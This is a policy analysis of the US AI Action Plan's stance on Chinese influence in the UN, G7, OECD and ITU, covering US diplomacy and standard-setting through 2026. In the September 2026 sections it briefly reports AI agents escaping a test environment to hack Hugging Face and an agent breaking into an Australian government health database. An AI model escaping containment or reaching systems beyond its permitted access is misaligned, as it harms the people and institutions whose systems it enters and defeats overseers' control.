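# The US AI Action Plan and Chinese Influence in International AI Bodies

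## What the Action Plan says about international bodies, and what US policy was before

America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published on 23 July 2025, recommends more than 90 steps for federal agencies. It groups them into three pillars: speeding up AI innovation, building infrastructure such as data centres and energy supply, and leading in international diplomacy and security. The third pillar includes a passage of three sentences and one recommendation under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". It concerns organisations in which governments, and sometimes companies, agree on principles and technical standards for AI. Since 2019 these organisations have produced a good deal of text about AI, nearly all of it voluntary, and American officials helped to write much of it. The passage marks a change in how the US government regards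 that work.

### Who wrote it, and what force it has

The Action Plan originated in Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January 2025, three days after his inauguration. The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave three of his advisers 180 days to write a plan for doing so (Federal Register, 2025). CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists the plan's authors as Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, Secretary of State and acting national security adviser. Kratsios's office led the drafting, drew on more than 10,000 public comments and oversees implementation, according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a congressional hearing.

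Rubio therefore put his name to a recommendation that his own department was to carry out. Kratsios had worked on the subject for longer. As US chief technology officer in Trump's first term, he had the job of explaining in 2019 and 2020 why the United States was joining international AI initiatives.

The Action Plan is not law. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes it as "not a formally binding document" and says it requires no agency or company to take any specific action. Crowell & Moring (2025), another law firm, took the same view. Trump did sign three executive orders on the day of publication that instruct agencies to act. According to the House Science Committee, they cover the AI systems that the government buys, permits for data centres and exports of American AI. None of them concerns international bodies, so the governance passage rests on the Action Plan alone. That matters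 less here than it would for building permits, because a president can change what American diplomats argue for at the UN without a new statute, through an instruction from the Secretary of State.

### Six bodies, three complaints, one recommendation

The Action Plan names six organisations in its governance passage and adds "and others". The six differ a great deal, above all in whether China has a seat.

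| Body | What it is | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations (UN) | Organisation of 193 states, whose General Assembly adopts non-binding resolutions on AI | Member |
| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | Group of mostly wealthy democracies that issues policy recommendations | Not a member |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU taking part | Not a member |
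| G20 | Nineteen large economies, the EU and the African Union | Member |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | UN agency in which states and companies write telecommunications standards | Member, as are Chinese companies |
| Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) | Californian non-profit that coordinates internet domain names and addresses | No state is a member; China sits on the committee of governments that advises it |

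The full wording is in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy held by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. The plan notes that international bodies have proposed AI governance frameworks and development strategies, and it offers American support to like-minded nations that work together on AI. The White House objects that too many of the bodies' efforts have called for "burdensome regulations", or for loosely worded "codes of conduct" whose "cultural agendas" conflict with American values, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies "attempting to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance".

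The White House's complaint about regulation is that these bodies have encouraged governments to regulate AI at home. None of the six can itself impose an AI regulation on an American company. General Assembly resolutions and OECD recommendations are not binding, and an ITU standard is voluntary until a law or a contract requires it.

In this passage, the Action Plan does not name the codes of conduct or define "cultural agendas". The most likely candidate for the codes is the voluntary code for AI developers that came out of the G7's Hiroshima Process in 2023. The closest guide to the meaning of "cultural agendas" is in the first pillar, where the White House recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its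 voluntary guide to managing AI risks.

The Action Plan's criticism of international bodies mentions China only in the complaint about surveillance standards. That complaint concerns Chinese companies rather than the Chinese government, and surveillance technologies rather than AI in general. It fits the ITU well, because companies can join and propose standards there, but it fits the OECD and the G7 badly. Chinese firms might influence those two indirectly, for instance by lobbying a member government, but the White House gives no example. Its objection to them must rest mainly on texts on regulation and codes of conduct that American allies wanted. The United States agreed to those texts too, because both bodies work by consensus, so the White House is partly disputing the judgement of earlier American administrations.

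Commentators disagree about how to read the passage. Soon after the plan was published, Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher on internet governance, concluded in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* (2025) that Washington was more annoyed by regulation and codes of conduct than by Chinese influence. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* takes the opposite view, that the White House alleges Chinese interference in the regulations and codes themselves. The grammar favours Mok, because an "or" separates the complaint about Chinese companies from the rest, but the heading supports the other reading by putting everything under Chinese influence. Perhaps the drafters believed that any rule that slows American firms helps Chinese ones. That belief would connect the three complaints, but it is not stated in the text.

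The recommendation, a single sentence, is for the State and Commerce Departments to use the US position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to argue for approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The heading names China, but the recommendation refers only to "authoritarian influence". The law firm Davis Polk took the sentence to mean that the United States would participate actively in these bodies, which is the natural reading, and the sentence contains no instruction to leave any of them.

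The passage on international bodies also sets no budget or deadline and does not name a body to start with. The lack of a budget fits the rest of the Action Plan, which does not call for large federal appropriations, as Steidler noted in *Five Things to Know from Today's White House AI Action Plan* on the day the plan appeared. The vagueness about the task is harder to explain, because other parts of the plan are more specific. One calls for meetings on AI testing at least twice a year, and the passages on export controls specify the legal tools to use against reluctant allies. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which Trump revoked, had given the Commerce Department 270 days to produce a plan for international work on AI standards.

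The Action Plan's most serious omission is a measure of success. Fewer calls for regulation and fewer Chinese proposals on surveillance standards would each address one of its complaints, but progress on one need not bring progress on the other. An American delegation could block a UN text on AI rules and leave China with more support there than before.

### 2019 and 2020: joining as a way to compete

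The first Trump administration had many of the same worries but drew a different conclusion. In May 2019 the OECD adopted AI principles covering inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, safety and accountability. The United States was one of 42 countries to approve them. In *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, Commerce Department official Fiona Alexander (2019) gave the government's reasons: the OECD was "unique in that its members share democratic values and a commitment to innovation", which made it a place where the United States could "promote a pro-innovation agenda".

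China's absence from the OECD was part of the principles' appeal. MIT Technology Review noted that China was not a member, and that the principles seemed to contrast with the use of AI there for face recognition and the surveillance of ethnic groups. Kratsios welcomed the principles in Paris, and in a speech there (a copy is on the website LittleSis) he called on every nation that shared American values to join in. A month later the G20, including China, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD text that the United States had helped to negotiate.

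France and Canada proposed the Global Partnership on AI in 2018 as a group to guide the responsible use of AI, and by 2020 the United States was the only G7 country that had not joined. Kratsios told Fox News that the administration had hesitated because the project was "overly focused on regulation", with too little attention to research and commercial use. In a January 2020 statement quoted by NTD, the White House had warned Europe and other allies against "heavy handed innovation-killing models".

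The United States joined anyway on 28 May 2020. *US Joins International AI Panel*, an Associated Press story in Manufacturing Business Technology, gives two reasons. First, American negotiators had spent a year getting the group's scope changed, and Kratsios said they had taken pains to ensure that it would have no role as a "standard-setting or policy-making body". Second, he said Chinese technology companies were "attempting to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance" at the United Nations, and that democracies needed shared principles as a counterweight. He told Fox News that China would not be able to join.

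The 2025 Action Plan, which Kratsios co-wrote, repeats the sentence about facial recognition almost word for word. In 2020 he had given it as his reason for entering an international body, but the plan includes it in a list of problems with such bodies.

Kratsios conceded that the first Trump administration had generally been sceptical of multilateral agreements, the South China Morning Post reported, but he defended this one as an exception that served as a check on China. The day after the United States joined, Trump announced that he was ending its relationship with the World Health Organization, which he accused of being under Chinese control. The administration was already responding to Chinese influence in two ways, withdrawing from a health body while joining an AI body that did not include China.

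### The Biden years: leading, sometimes with China

The Biden administration went further and took AI to the UN itself. In March 2024 the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, introduced a General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. On 14 March she presented it as a shared approach whose benefits should reach countries at every level of development (United Nations, 2024). The Assembly adopted it without a vote one week later, according to the meeting record in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) reports that China and 122 other countries co-sponsored it.

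The resolution was non-binding, but it contained the kind of language the White House would object to sixteen months later. AGORA's *UN General Assembly Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024) summarizes it as encouraging regulatory frameworks and inclusive participation in AI governance. Thomas-Greenfield told reporters that the UN's members had "chosen to govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us".

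China followed with a resolution on helping poorer countries build up their AI capacity, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024, again without a vote. The United States supported it (ABC News, *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*). More than 140 countries sponsored the resolution. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called it complementary to the American one and thanked the United States for its "positive role" (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2024). The US government was then restricting sales of advanced chips to China, but evidently saw no contradiction between this and supporting a Chinese resolution about training and access.

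China took no part in two other initiatives of 2024. On 5 September the United States signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first legally binding international AI treaty. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the EU, and the United States had joined the negotiations as an observer. American negotiators pressed for discretion over how to deal with private companies, and the final text gives each party that discretion. Signing did not bind the United States, and the Biden administration left office without ratifying the treaty.

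The other initiative was technical. In 2023 the administration set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST to test advanced models. In November 2024 it hosted the first meeting, in San Francisco, of an international network of such institutes, with nine other members including the UK, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the EU. The network was meant to let governments compare test methods and work towards common ones. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it tasks that included ensuring US "dominance of international AI standards", in the words of the House Science Committee.

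### Paris, February 2025

The United States broke with its earlier policy at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks into Trump's second term. France and India chaired the summit, the third in a series that began in Britain in November 2023. The United States and China had both signed the declaration at the first summit. In Paris, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the UK refused.

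Vice President JD Vance used his speech there to warn governments against excessive regulation of AI and against buying technology from authoritarian states. A year later, at the next summit in New Delhi, Kratsios said the speech was meant to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", according to the White House text, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). The US was therefore already making its complaints about regulation and authoritarian governments five months before the Action Plan, and was already willing to stay out of a text that China had signed.

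### What continued and what changed

| | First Trump term | Biden | February to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Rival to keep out of AI bodies | Rival, but a possible co-sponsor at the UN | Rival whose influence in AI bodies the US should counter |
| AI regulation | Light; warned allies against heavy rules | UN text encouraged national frameworks; latitude for companies in the treaty | Light; "burdensome" rules are a main complaint |
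| Bodies without China | Joined, after bargaining over scope | Joined or led | On the list of complaints |
| Usual move | Negotiate changes, then sign | Draft the text and gather sponsors | Refuse the text; argue for American approaches |

The United States treated China as a rival in all three periods. Both Trump administrations preferred light rules, and even under Biden most of what the United States promoted abroad was voluntary. Two of the three complaints in the governance passage, those about regulation and Chinese influence, therefore date back to at least 2020.

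The objection to "cultural agendas" is newer. The first Trump administration joined the Global Partnership on AI even though its founding principles included "inclusion" and "diversity", and the administration's published objections were about regulation. The use of the phrase "American values" has also changed. In 2020, Kratsios used it to distinguish the democracies from China. The Action Plan's governance passage also uses it to distinguish the US position from codes of conduct, a form of guidance that US partners in the G7 had adopted.

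The larger change is in method. Kratsios and his colleagues disliked the first design of the Global Partnership, negotiated until it suited them, and joined. In Paris, the United States had a similar kind of objection and refused to sign. The governance passage falls somewhere between the two. It keeps the United States in the organisations and tells its diplomats to argue, but it contains no American text for others to support, whereas there was one in March 2024. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* welcomed the aim of countering China in governance bodies, but found that the Action Plan treats partners largely as potential customers or as obstacles. That is an awkward starting point in bodies where the United States needs other countries' votes.

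A defender of the new policy could fairly criticize the older method because American leadership at the UN did not stop China from leading there too. The American resolution of 2024 attracted 123 co-sponsors, and the Chinese one, fifteen weeks later and with American help, attracted more than 140. Still, the Biden administration had a part in both texts, which it could not have had if the US had stayed out.

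US policy toward UN bodies was mixed in the summer of 2025. On 22 July, the day before the Action Plan appeared, the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, which has its own recommendation on AI ethics. But as Mok noted, Rubio had already endorsed the ITU's American secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, for a second term, more than a year before the vote.

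## How the United States acts in the UN, the G7 and the OECD

The governance passage instructed American diplomats to argue for the US position inside international organisations. They have continued to do so in the G7, where the United States has kept agreeing to voluntary texts on AI. At the UN, they have mainly argued since September 2025 that the organisation should not govern AI at all.

### How these forums make AI policy

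| Forum | What it produces on AI | How it decides | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Resolutions, which can also create new bodies | By consensus, or by majority if a member asks for a vote | Recommendation |
| UN Security Council | Debates and briefings | Nine of 15 votes, with a veto for China, France, Russia, the UK and the US | Can bind every state, but its AI meetings of September 2025 and 2026 were discussions only |
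| OECD | Principles, definitions and reports | By consensus | Political commitment |
| G7 | Leaders' statements and voluntary codes for companies | By consensus | Political commitment |
| AI summits, such as New Delhi in 2026 | Declarations | Each government chooses whether to endorse | Political commitment |

None of these texts is a treaty, which would bind the governments that ratify it. The Security Council could in theory impose obligations, but the United States can veto them.

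Voluntary texts still matter because legislators borrow from them. The EU's binding AI Act defines an "AI system" in nearly the same words as the OECD does. A definition that governments agreed on at the OECD can therefore become law for American companies across the EU, which gives the White House a fair reason to care what these bodies publish.

### The UN in 2025: consent, then refusal

In September 2024, while Biden was still president, UN members promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of all member states. The idea came from a UN advisory body that wanted something like the existing panels on climate change and atomic radiation, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the details. In August 2025, a month after the Action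 Plan appeared, the General Assembly passed a resolution setting up the panel and the meeting, which is called the Global Dialogue.

The United States let the AI text pass without a vote, though it was evidently willing to stand alone on another text that morning. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the American delegation asked for a vote on a text about the UN's cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against it.

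The American position hardened within weeks. On 24 September Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He argued that broad overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". The United Nations' meeting summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, reports that he also attacked "ideological fixations" on social equity, climate and existential risk. That list shows what the White House means by "cultural agendas" more clearly than the governance passage does.

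Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called it a misrepresentation to say that the UN was getting into regulation. He told NBC News, in *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, that regulation would stay with sovereign states and that the UN would only provide places to cooperate. Gill was right about the two new bodies, since neither can make rules. But Kratsios was right that some leaders wanted international regulation. In the same debate, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and a binding ban on autonomous weapons by 2026, and Panama's foreign minister called for an international regulatory framework for AI development.

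The UN launched the Global Dialogue in New York the next day. CSIS reports that the United States stayed away, although Microsoft and Meta took part, and that Meta encouraged other countries to follow the Action Plan.

### Withdrawals from other bodies

In January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations. None of the six bodies named in the Action Plan's passage on governance was among them. A few of the 66 did some work on AI, such as the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that has issued statements on AI and human rights, and the United Nations University, which does research on AI.

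The US exit from UNESCO, which takes effect at the end of December 2026, affects AI more directly. UNESCO helped review candidates for the UN scientific panel. By leaving, the United States also gives up a say in how UNESCO follows up on its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Its relation to the recommendation itself does not change, because it was not a member when UNESCO adopted it.

### February 2026: a vote against the panel, and a signature in New Delhi

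On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN scientific panel from a list that Guterres had proposed. The United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay voting with it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

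Lauren Lovelace, who spoke for the United States, called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She also complained that the selection had not been transparent, and said that the United States would not hand authority over AI to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes" (Associated Press, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

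The panel's membership gives little support to the Action Plan's worry about authoritarian influence. Guterres's list had two Chinese members and two Americans, all serving as individuals. One of the Chinese members runs a research institute in Shanghai and the other belongs to the state-backed Chinese Academy of Engineering, so it is reasonable to doubt how freely they could contradict Beijing. But they hold only two of the 40 seats. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

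Later that month Kratsios led the American delegation to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He told the audience, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and criticized the Global Dialogue by name for keeping up "a general atmosphere of fear". The United States then endorsed the summit's declaration, after refusing to endorse the one in Paris a year earlier. China also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories, and the official list later grew to 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

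The Americans could sign because of how the text is worded. The version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "governance", "regulation" or "safety". The signatories promise to respect national sovereignty and recognize the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Most of the rest takes note of projects that countries may choose to join, such as a shared collection of successful uses of AI.

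Within about ten days, the United States voted against a panel of scientists that its allies supported, and it joined China in signing a declaration on sharing the benefits of AI. In February it objected to giving the UN a role and to texts that dwell on risk, not to agreeing with China on a text.

### Geneva, July 2026

The Global Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 170 countries and 4,200 participants attended, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (EEAS, 2026), a report from the EU's diplomatic service. The United States attended this time, but at working level. The US speaker, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, talked about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing.

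The session produced no rules. Governments and others gave speeches on four themes: opportunities, the divide between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety and asked for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. At a Brookings discussion two weeks later, some participants called the session the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract and could not see what would follow.

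The UN scientific panel presented its first report there. It estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. Bengio and Ressa chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence. This makes it hard to describe the panel as an attempt to regulate AI, although governments that want regulation can still quote its report.

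### September 2026: the "globalist scheme"

Before leaders met for the General Assembly in September 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

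In his UN address on 22 September, Trump rejected international control of AI, calling it a "globalist scheme". He compared people who warn about AI to those who warn about global warming, and said he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution. But he added that "we have to be careful", as Kovac (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*.

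The next day France chaired the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of advanced AI, including loss of human control. The French foreign minister wanted countries to write rules together under the UN. Kratsios replied that fast progress was no reason to pause, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua. He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation notes. This was slightly softer than his speech a year before, because it accepted that dialogue could take place.

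The heads of two American AI companies asked the Council for more than their government wanted. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common international standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of AI systems. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Both companies have commercial reasons to prefer one set of rules to many, but their requests still make it harder for the White House to argue that international coordination on AI is simply a burden on American industry.

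The American position got some support from Russia, an awkward supporter for the United States to have. Russia's delegate told the Council that each state should decide its own controls on AI.

### The G7 and the OECD

The governance passage criticizes the G7 and the OECD alongside the UN, but the United States has treated those two quite differently from the UN. It has not left either one or made speeches rejecting their work on AI. This is probably partly because both work by consensus, so American negotiators can remove a sentence before it is published, whereas in the General Assembly they have one vote in 193.

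In June 2025, five weeks before the Action Plan, G7 leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity at their summit in Canada. It was mostly about helping small businesses and governments adopt AI and about supplying the energy for it, which suited the US government well.

The G7's best-known work on AI is the Hiroshima Process, which Japan started in 2023. Under its code of conduct, companies that build the most advanced systems should test for risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, and share information about incidents. The OECD runs a voluntary reporting framework in which companies answer a questionnaire about how they follow the code. It publishes the answers so that customers and governments can compare them.

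Officials updated the framework around the time of a G7 digital ministers' meeting in May 2026. The new version draws on more sources of data, and its supporters are encouraging wider use of the OECD's system for classifying AI incidents. But Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 leaders' texts from their meeting in Évian, France, a month later did not mention the Hiroshima Process. American dislike of codes of conduct could explain the omission, as could the priorities of the French hosts, who invited the heads of AI companies to lunch with the leaders and steered much of the discussion towards supply chains and infrastructure.

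The G7 leaders at Évian adopted a declaration on protecting children online. They called for companies to design AI for safety from the start and match chatbots' language to a child's age, and for advanced economies to move from separate national rules towards a common framework. Kratsios had said nearly the opposite in New Delhi, where he insisted that AI governance "must be local". A State Department official offered a way to reconcile the two positions that same month, opposing global AI standards but seeing value in coordination on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Under that distinction, governments may cooperate against AI-generated child abuse images but should not write general rules for AI together.

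### What China offers instead

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan. According to CSIS's summary, it treats the UN as the main place for governing AI and ties rule-making to closing the gap between rich and poor countries. Two months later Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, spoke immediately after Kratsios in the Security Council and supported a "central role" for the UN. He also criticized "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American controls on chip exports.

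Chinese diplomats have repeated this message at each stage since. After the February vote, they urged the UN scientific panel to make capacity-building (help with skills and infrastructure) a "core issue". In Geneva, their ambassador spoke on "Bridging AI Divides", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). According to CSIS, Beijing wants to weaken American leadership and win goodwill, and rules made by international consensus would dilute American influence. That seems right, but many poorer countries want the same things for their own reasons. The consultations before the Geneva session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

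China wants the UN to be the centre of AI governance, but it did not back a call for binding limits on its own developers. Before the September 2026 General Assembly, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Neither China nor the United States supported the call, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

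### Does American refusal help China?

Setting out the administration's case in New Delhi, Kratsios said that public trust depends on policies that protect the public interest, and that governments should make these policies nationally and sector by sector. He objected that under international governance, distant officials would focus on speculative risks, protect the leading companies and leave developing countries behind. As a warning, he cited nuclear power, which he said fear had held back for decades. In his view, countries that want control over AI should buy the best available technology, which he said was American, and run it themselves. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary on his 2025 Security Council speech, praised him for making clear that the UN would not dictate American policy.

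This argument is weak because some of the harm crosses borders. On the day of the Security Council meeting in September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia can regulate AI companies within its territory, but it has much less control over tests that an American company runs elsewhere. The White House seems to accept part of this. Later that week, Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit in Washington. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments then agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November. Trump was therefore willing to discuss AI risks with the government whose influence the Action Plan wants to counter, as long as the talks were bilateral.

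Critics also say the refusals leave room for China. CSIS wrote of a "leadership vacuum" that Beijing appeared ready to fill. But it also said that a forum on AI has limited relevance without the country that leads in the technology, which is the main reason to doubt that China would gain much by filling the vacuum.

Events up to December 2026 partly support each side. American opposition did not stop the UN scientific panel or the Global Dialogue. In the February vote, the United States voted on the opposite side from its closest allies, while China voted with them. Chinese diplomats could present themselves as defenders of the UN while giving up almost nothing. But China did not take charge of either body. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Geneva session, and the panel's report covered loss of control over AI as well as the access and development issues that Beijing stresses. China has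 also had no rules to shape, because neither body has made any.

This also weakens the American case for voting no. If the UN cannot impose rules, the United States would have given up little sovereignty by taking part, and its diplomats could have argued for adoption and growth from the start, as Strickland eventually did in Geneva. A better defence of the vote is that forums acquire powers over time, and that a government should object before they do. The next test of that argument will come soon, because the Global Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, after which it will need a new decision from the General Assembly to continue.

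## Who writes AI standards, and how much China shapes them

UN debates about AI mostly produce principles and promises. Technical standards are more detailed. One might specify how a camera system stores the image of a face, and another how a laboratory should measure a model's error rate. Engineers, most of whom work for companies, write most of these standards. The governance passage's one specific accusation against China, about facial recognition and surveillance, concerns technical standards.

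### How a draft becomes a standard

A member state or company starts work on an ITU standard by sending a written proposal to a study group, the committee responsible for a subject. If the group takes the topic on, it names an editor, who often works for the company that made the proposal, and members revise the draft over several meetings. This usually takes about two years. Once the group considers the text ready, the ITU posts it for a four-week "last call". If nobody raises a substantive objection, it becomes an ITU Recommendation, the organisation's name for a standard.

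Texts that affect regulation or policy follow a slower route that gives governments more control. The ITU consults its member states for at least three months, and 70% of those that reply must agree to let the study group decide. The group can then approve the text only if no member state at the meeting opposes it, so an American delegate who attends can block it. One state's objection cannot block a text that the group treats as purely technical.

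In ISO/IEC SC 42, the joint AI committee of two international standards organisations, each national body has one vote. A national body proposes a project, which goes ahead if a majority back it and several countries promise experts. A working group writes a draft, the committee comments on it, and the national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's active members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The process often takes three years.

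The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, holds the American vote and relies on a committee of experts from companies, universities and federal agencies, while a government agency holds China's vote. The Chinese counterpart to SC 42 has its secretariat at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025).

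An expert's nationality can be a poor guide to whose interests they serve. ANSI has run SC 42's secretariat since the committee began in 2017, but the committee's first chair, Wael William Diab, was working for the Chinese company Huawei at the time.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Trade law gives international standards some of their weight. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. A country that departs from an international standard may have to justify its decision to its trading partners.

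Public purchasing has a more direct effect. If a city requires the cameras it buys to meet a standard, a company that wrote the standard around its own product has an advantage over other bidders. Poorer countries may also adopt ITU texts as national policy because they lack the engineers to write their own. The texts are free and come from a UN agency, whereas ISO charges for most of its standards.

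Legislators can also write standards into law. Companies that follow approved European standards are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the EU's AI Act. European committees fell behind in writing those standards, which was one reason the EU decided to defer the act's high-risk obligations, by 16 months according to Tanner and colleagues.

One facial recognition standard unrelated to Chinese surveillance sets the format for the photographs stored in electronic passports. An ISO/IEC biometrics committee wrote it, and the UN's aviation agency adopted it. ANSI runs that committee's secretariat too. The standard has had far more practical effect than most ITU texts on cameras, because border agencies everywhere need to read each other's passports.

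### The surveillance proposals at the ITU

The Action Plan's complaint goes back to a December 2019 *Financial Times* report based on leaked ITU documents. It said that the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, the security camera maker Dahua, and the state-owned operator China Telecom were proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and surveillance of cities and vehicles. Kratsios made the complaint publicly six months later, when the United States joined the Global Partnership on AI.

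Some of the drafts went beyond making equipment compatible. One on facial recognition described uses such as checking people in public places for the police and monitoring employees' attendance. It also listed features that a database should store, including race and skin colour. Human rights lawyers objected that this was policy presented as a technical standard. ITU study groups have few privacy or human rights specialists to raise such objections, while the companies that would sell the equipment have a commercial interest in attending.

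ZTE and China Telecom also proposed a standard for street lights that could carry video cameras. The ITU has since published a standard on smart street lights. It had already published requirements for "intelligent visual surveillance" in 2015, and in 2019 it added an architecture describing how the cameras, analysis software and databases in such systems fit together. The complaint therefore has a real basis, since Chinese companies proposed these standards and the ITU approved standards in this field.

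Showing who used the standards is much harder. In 2019, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, counted 63 countries with AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies and 32 with technology from American ones. But governments buy cameras because of price, financing and what the police ask for. A sale of Dahua equipment in an ITU member country does not show that an ITU standard helped win the contract.

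The US government also influences this market through NIST, which has tested face recognition software since 2000 and publishes the results. Chinese companies have entered their products and advertised their scores. A ranking by accuracy is probably more useful to a buyer than an ITU description of how the parts of a system should connect.

### How much influence China has

Chinese participation in international standards bodies has grown. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that China had sent the ITU 830 technical documents on wired communications in a single year, more than South Korea, the United States and Japan combined. Chinese nationals have also held the top posts. Zhao Houlin was ITU secretary-general from 2015 to 2022, Zhang Xiaogang was president of ISO from 2015 to 2017, and Shu Yinbiao became president of the IEC in 2020. But in the early 2020s China ran roughly a tenth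 of ISO's technical committees and subcommittees, fewer than Germany or the United States.

Counting documents overstates China's influence for two reasons. Chinese local governments have paid companies bonuses for work on international standards, which rewards them for submitting more. American technology companies also put much of their effort into other organisations, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's basic protocols, so a large Chinese share at the ITU partly reflects American absence.

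The failure of "New IP" shows that submitting many proposals and holding senior posts can achieve little without wider support. In 2019 Huawei, two Chinese telecoms operators and China's industry ministry asked the ITU to work on this redesign of the internet's core protocol. Western governments and internet engineers objected that it duplicated existing work and could give states more control over networks. By the end of 2020 the ITU's study groups had declined to take it on, even though a Chinese national headed the ITU.

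Matt Sheehan and Jacob Feldgoise of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (2023) that Chinese companies had gained influence mainly because their technology had improved, and that Beijing could not simply push weak proposals through committees of engineers. The political scientist Nora von Ingersleben-Seip (2023) found that American and Chinese experts cooperated readily on technical AI standards, while their governments were much less willing to agree on ethical ones. If that is right, the Action Plan's main concern is with technical standards, where rivalry matters least.

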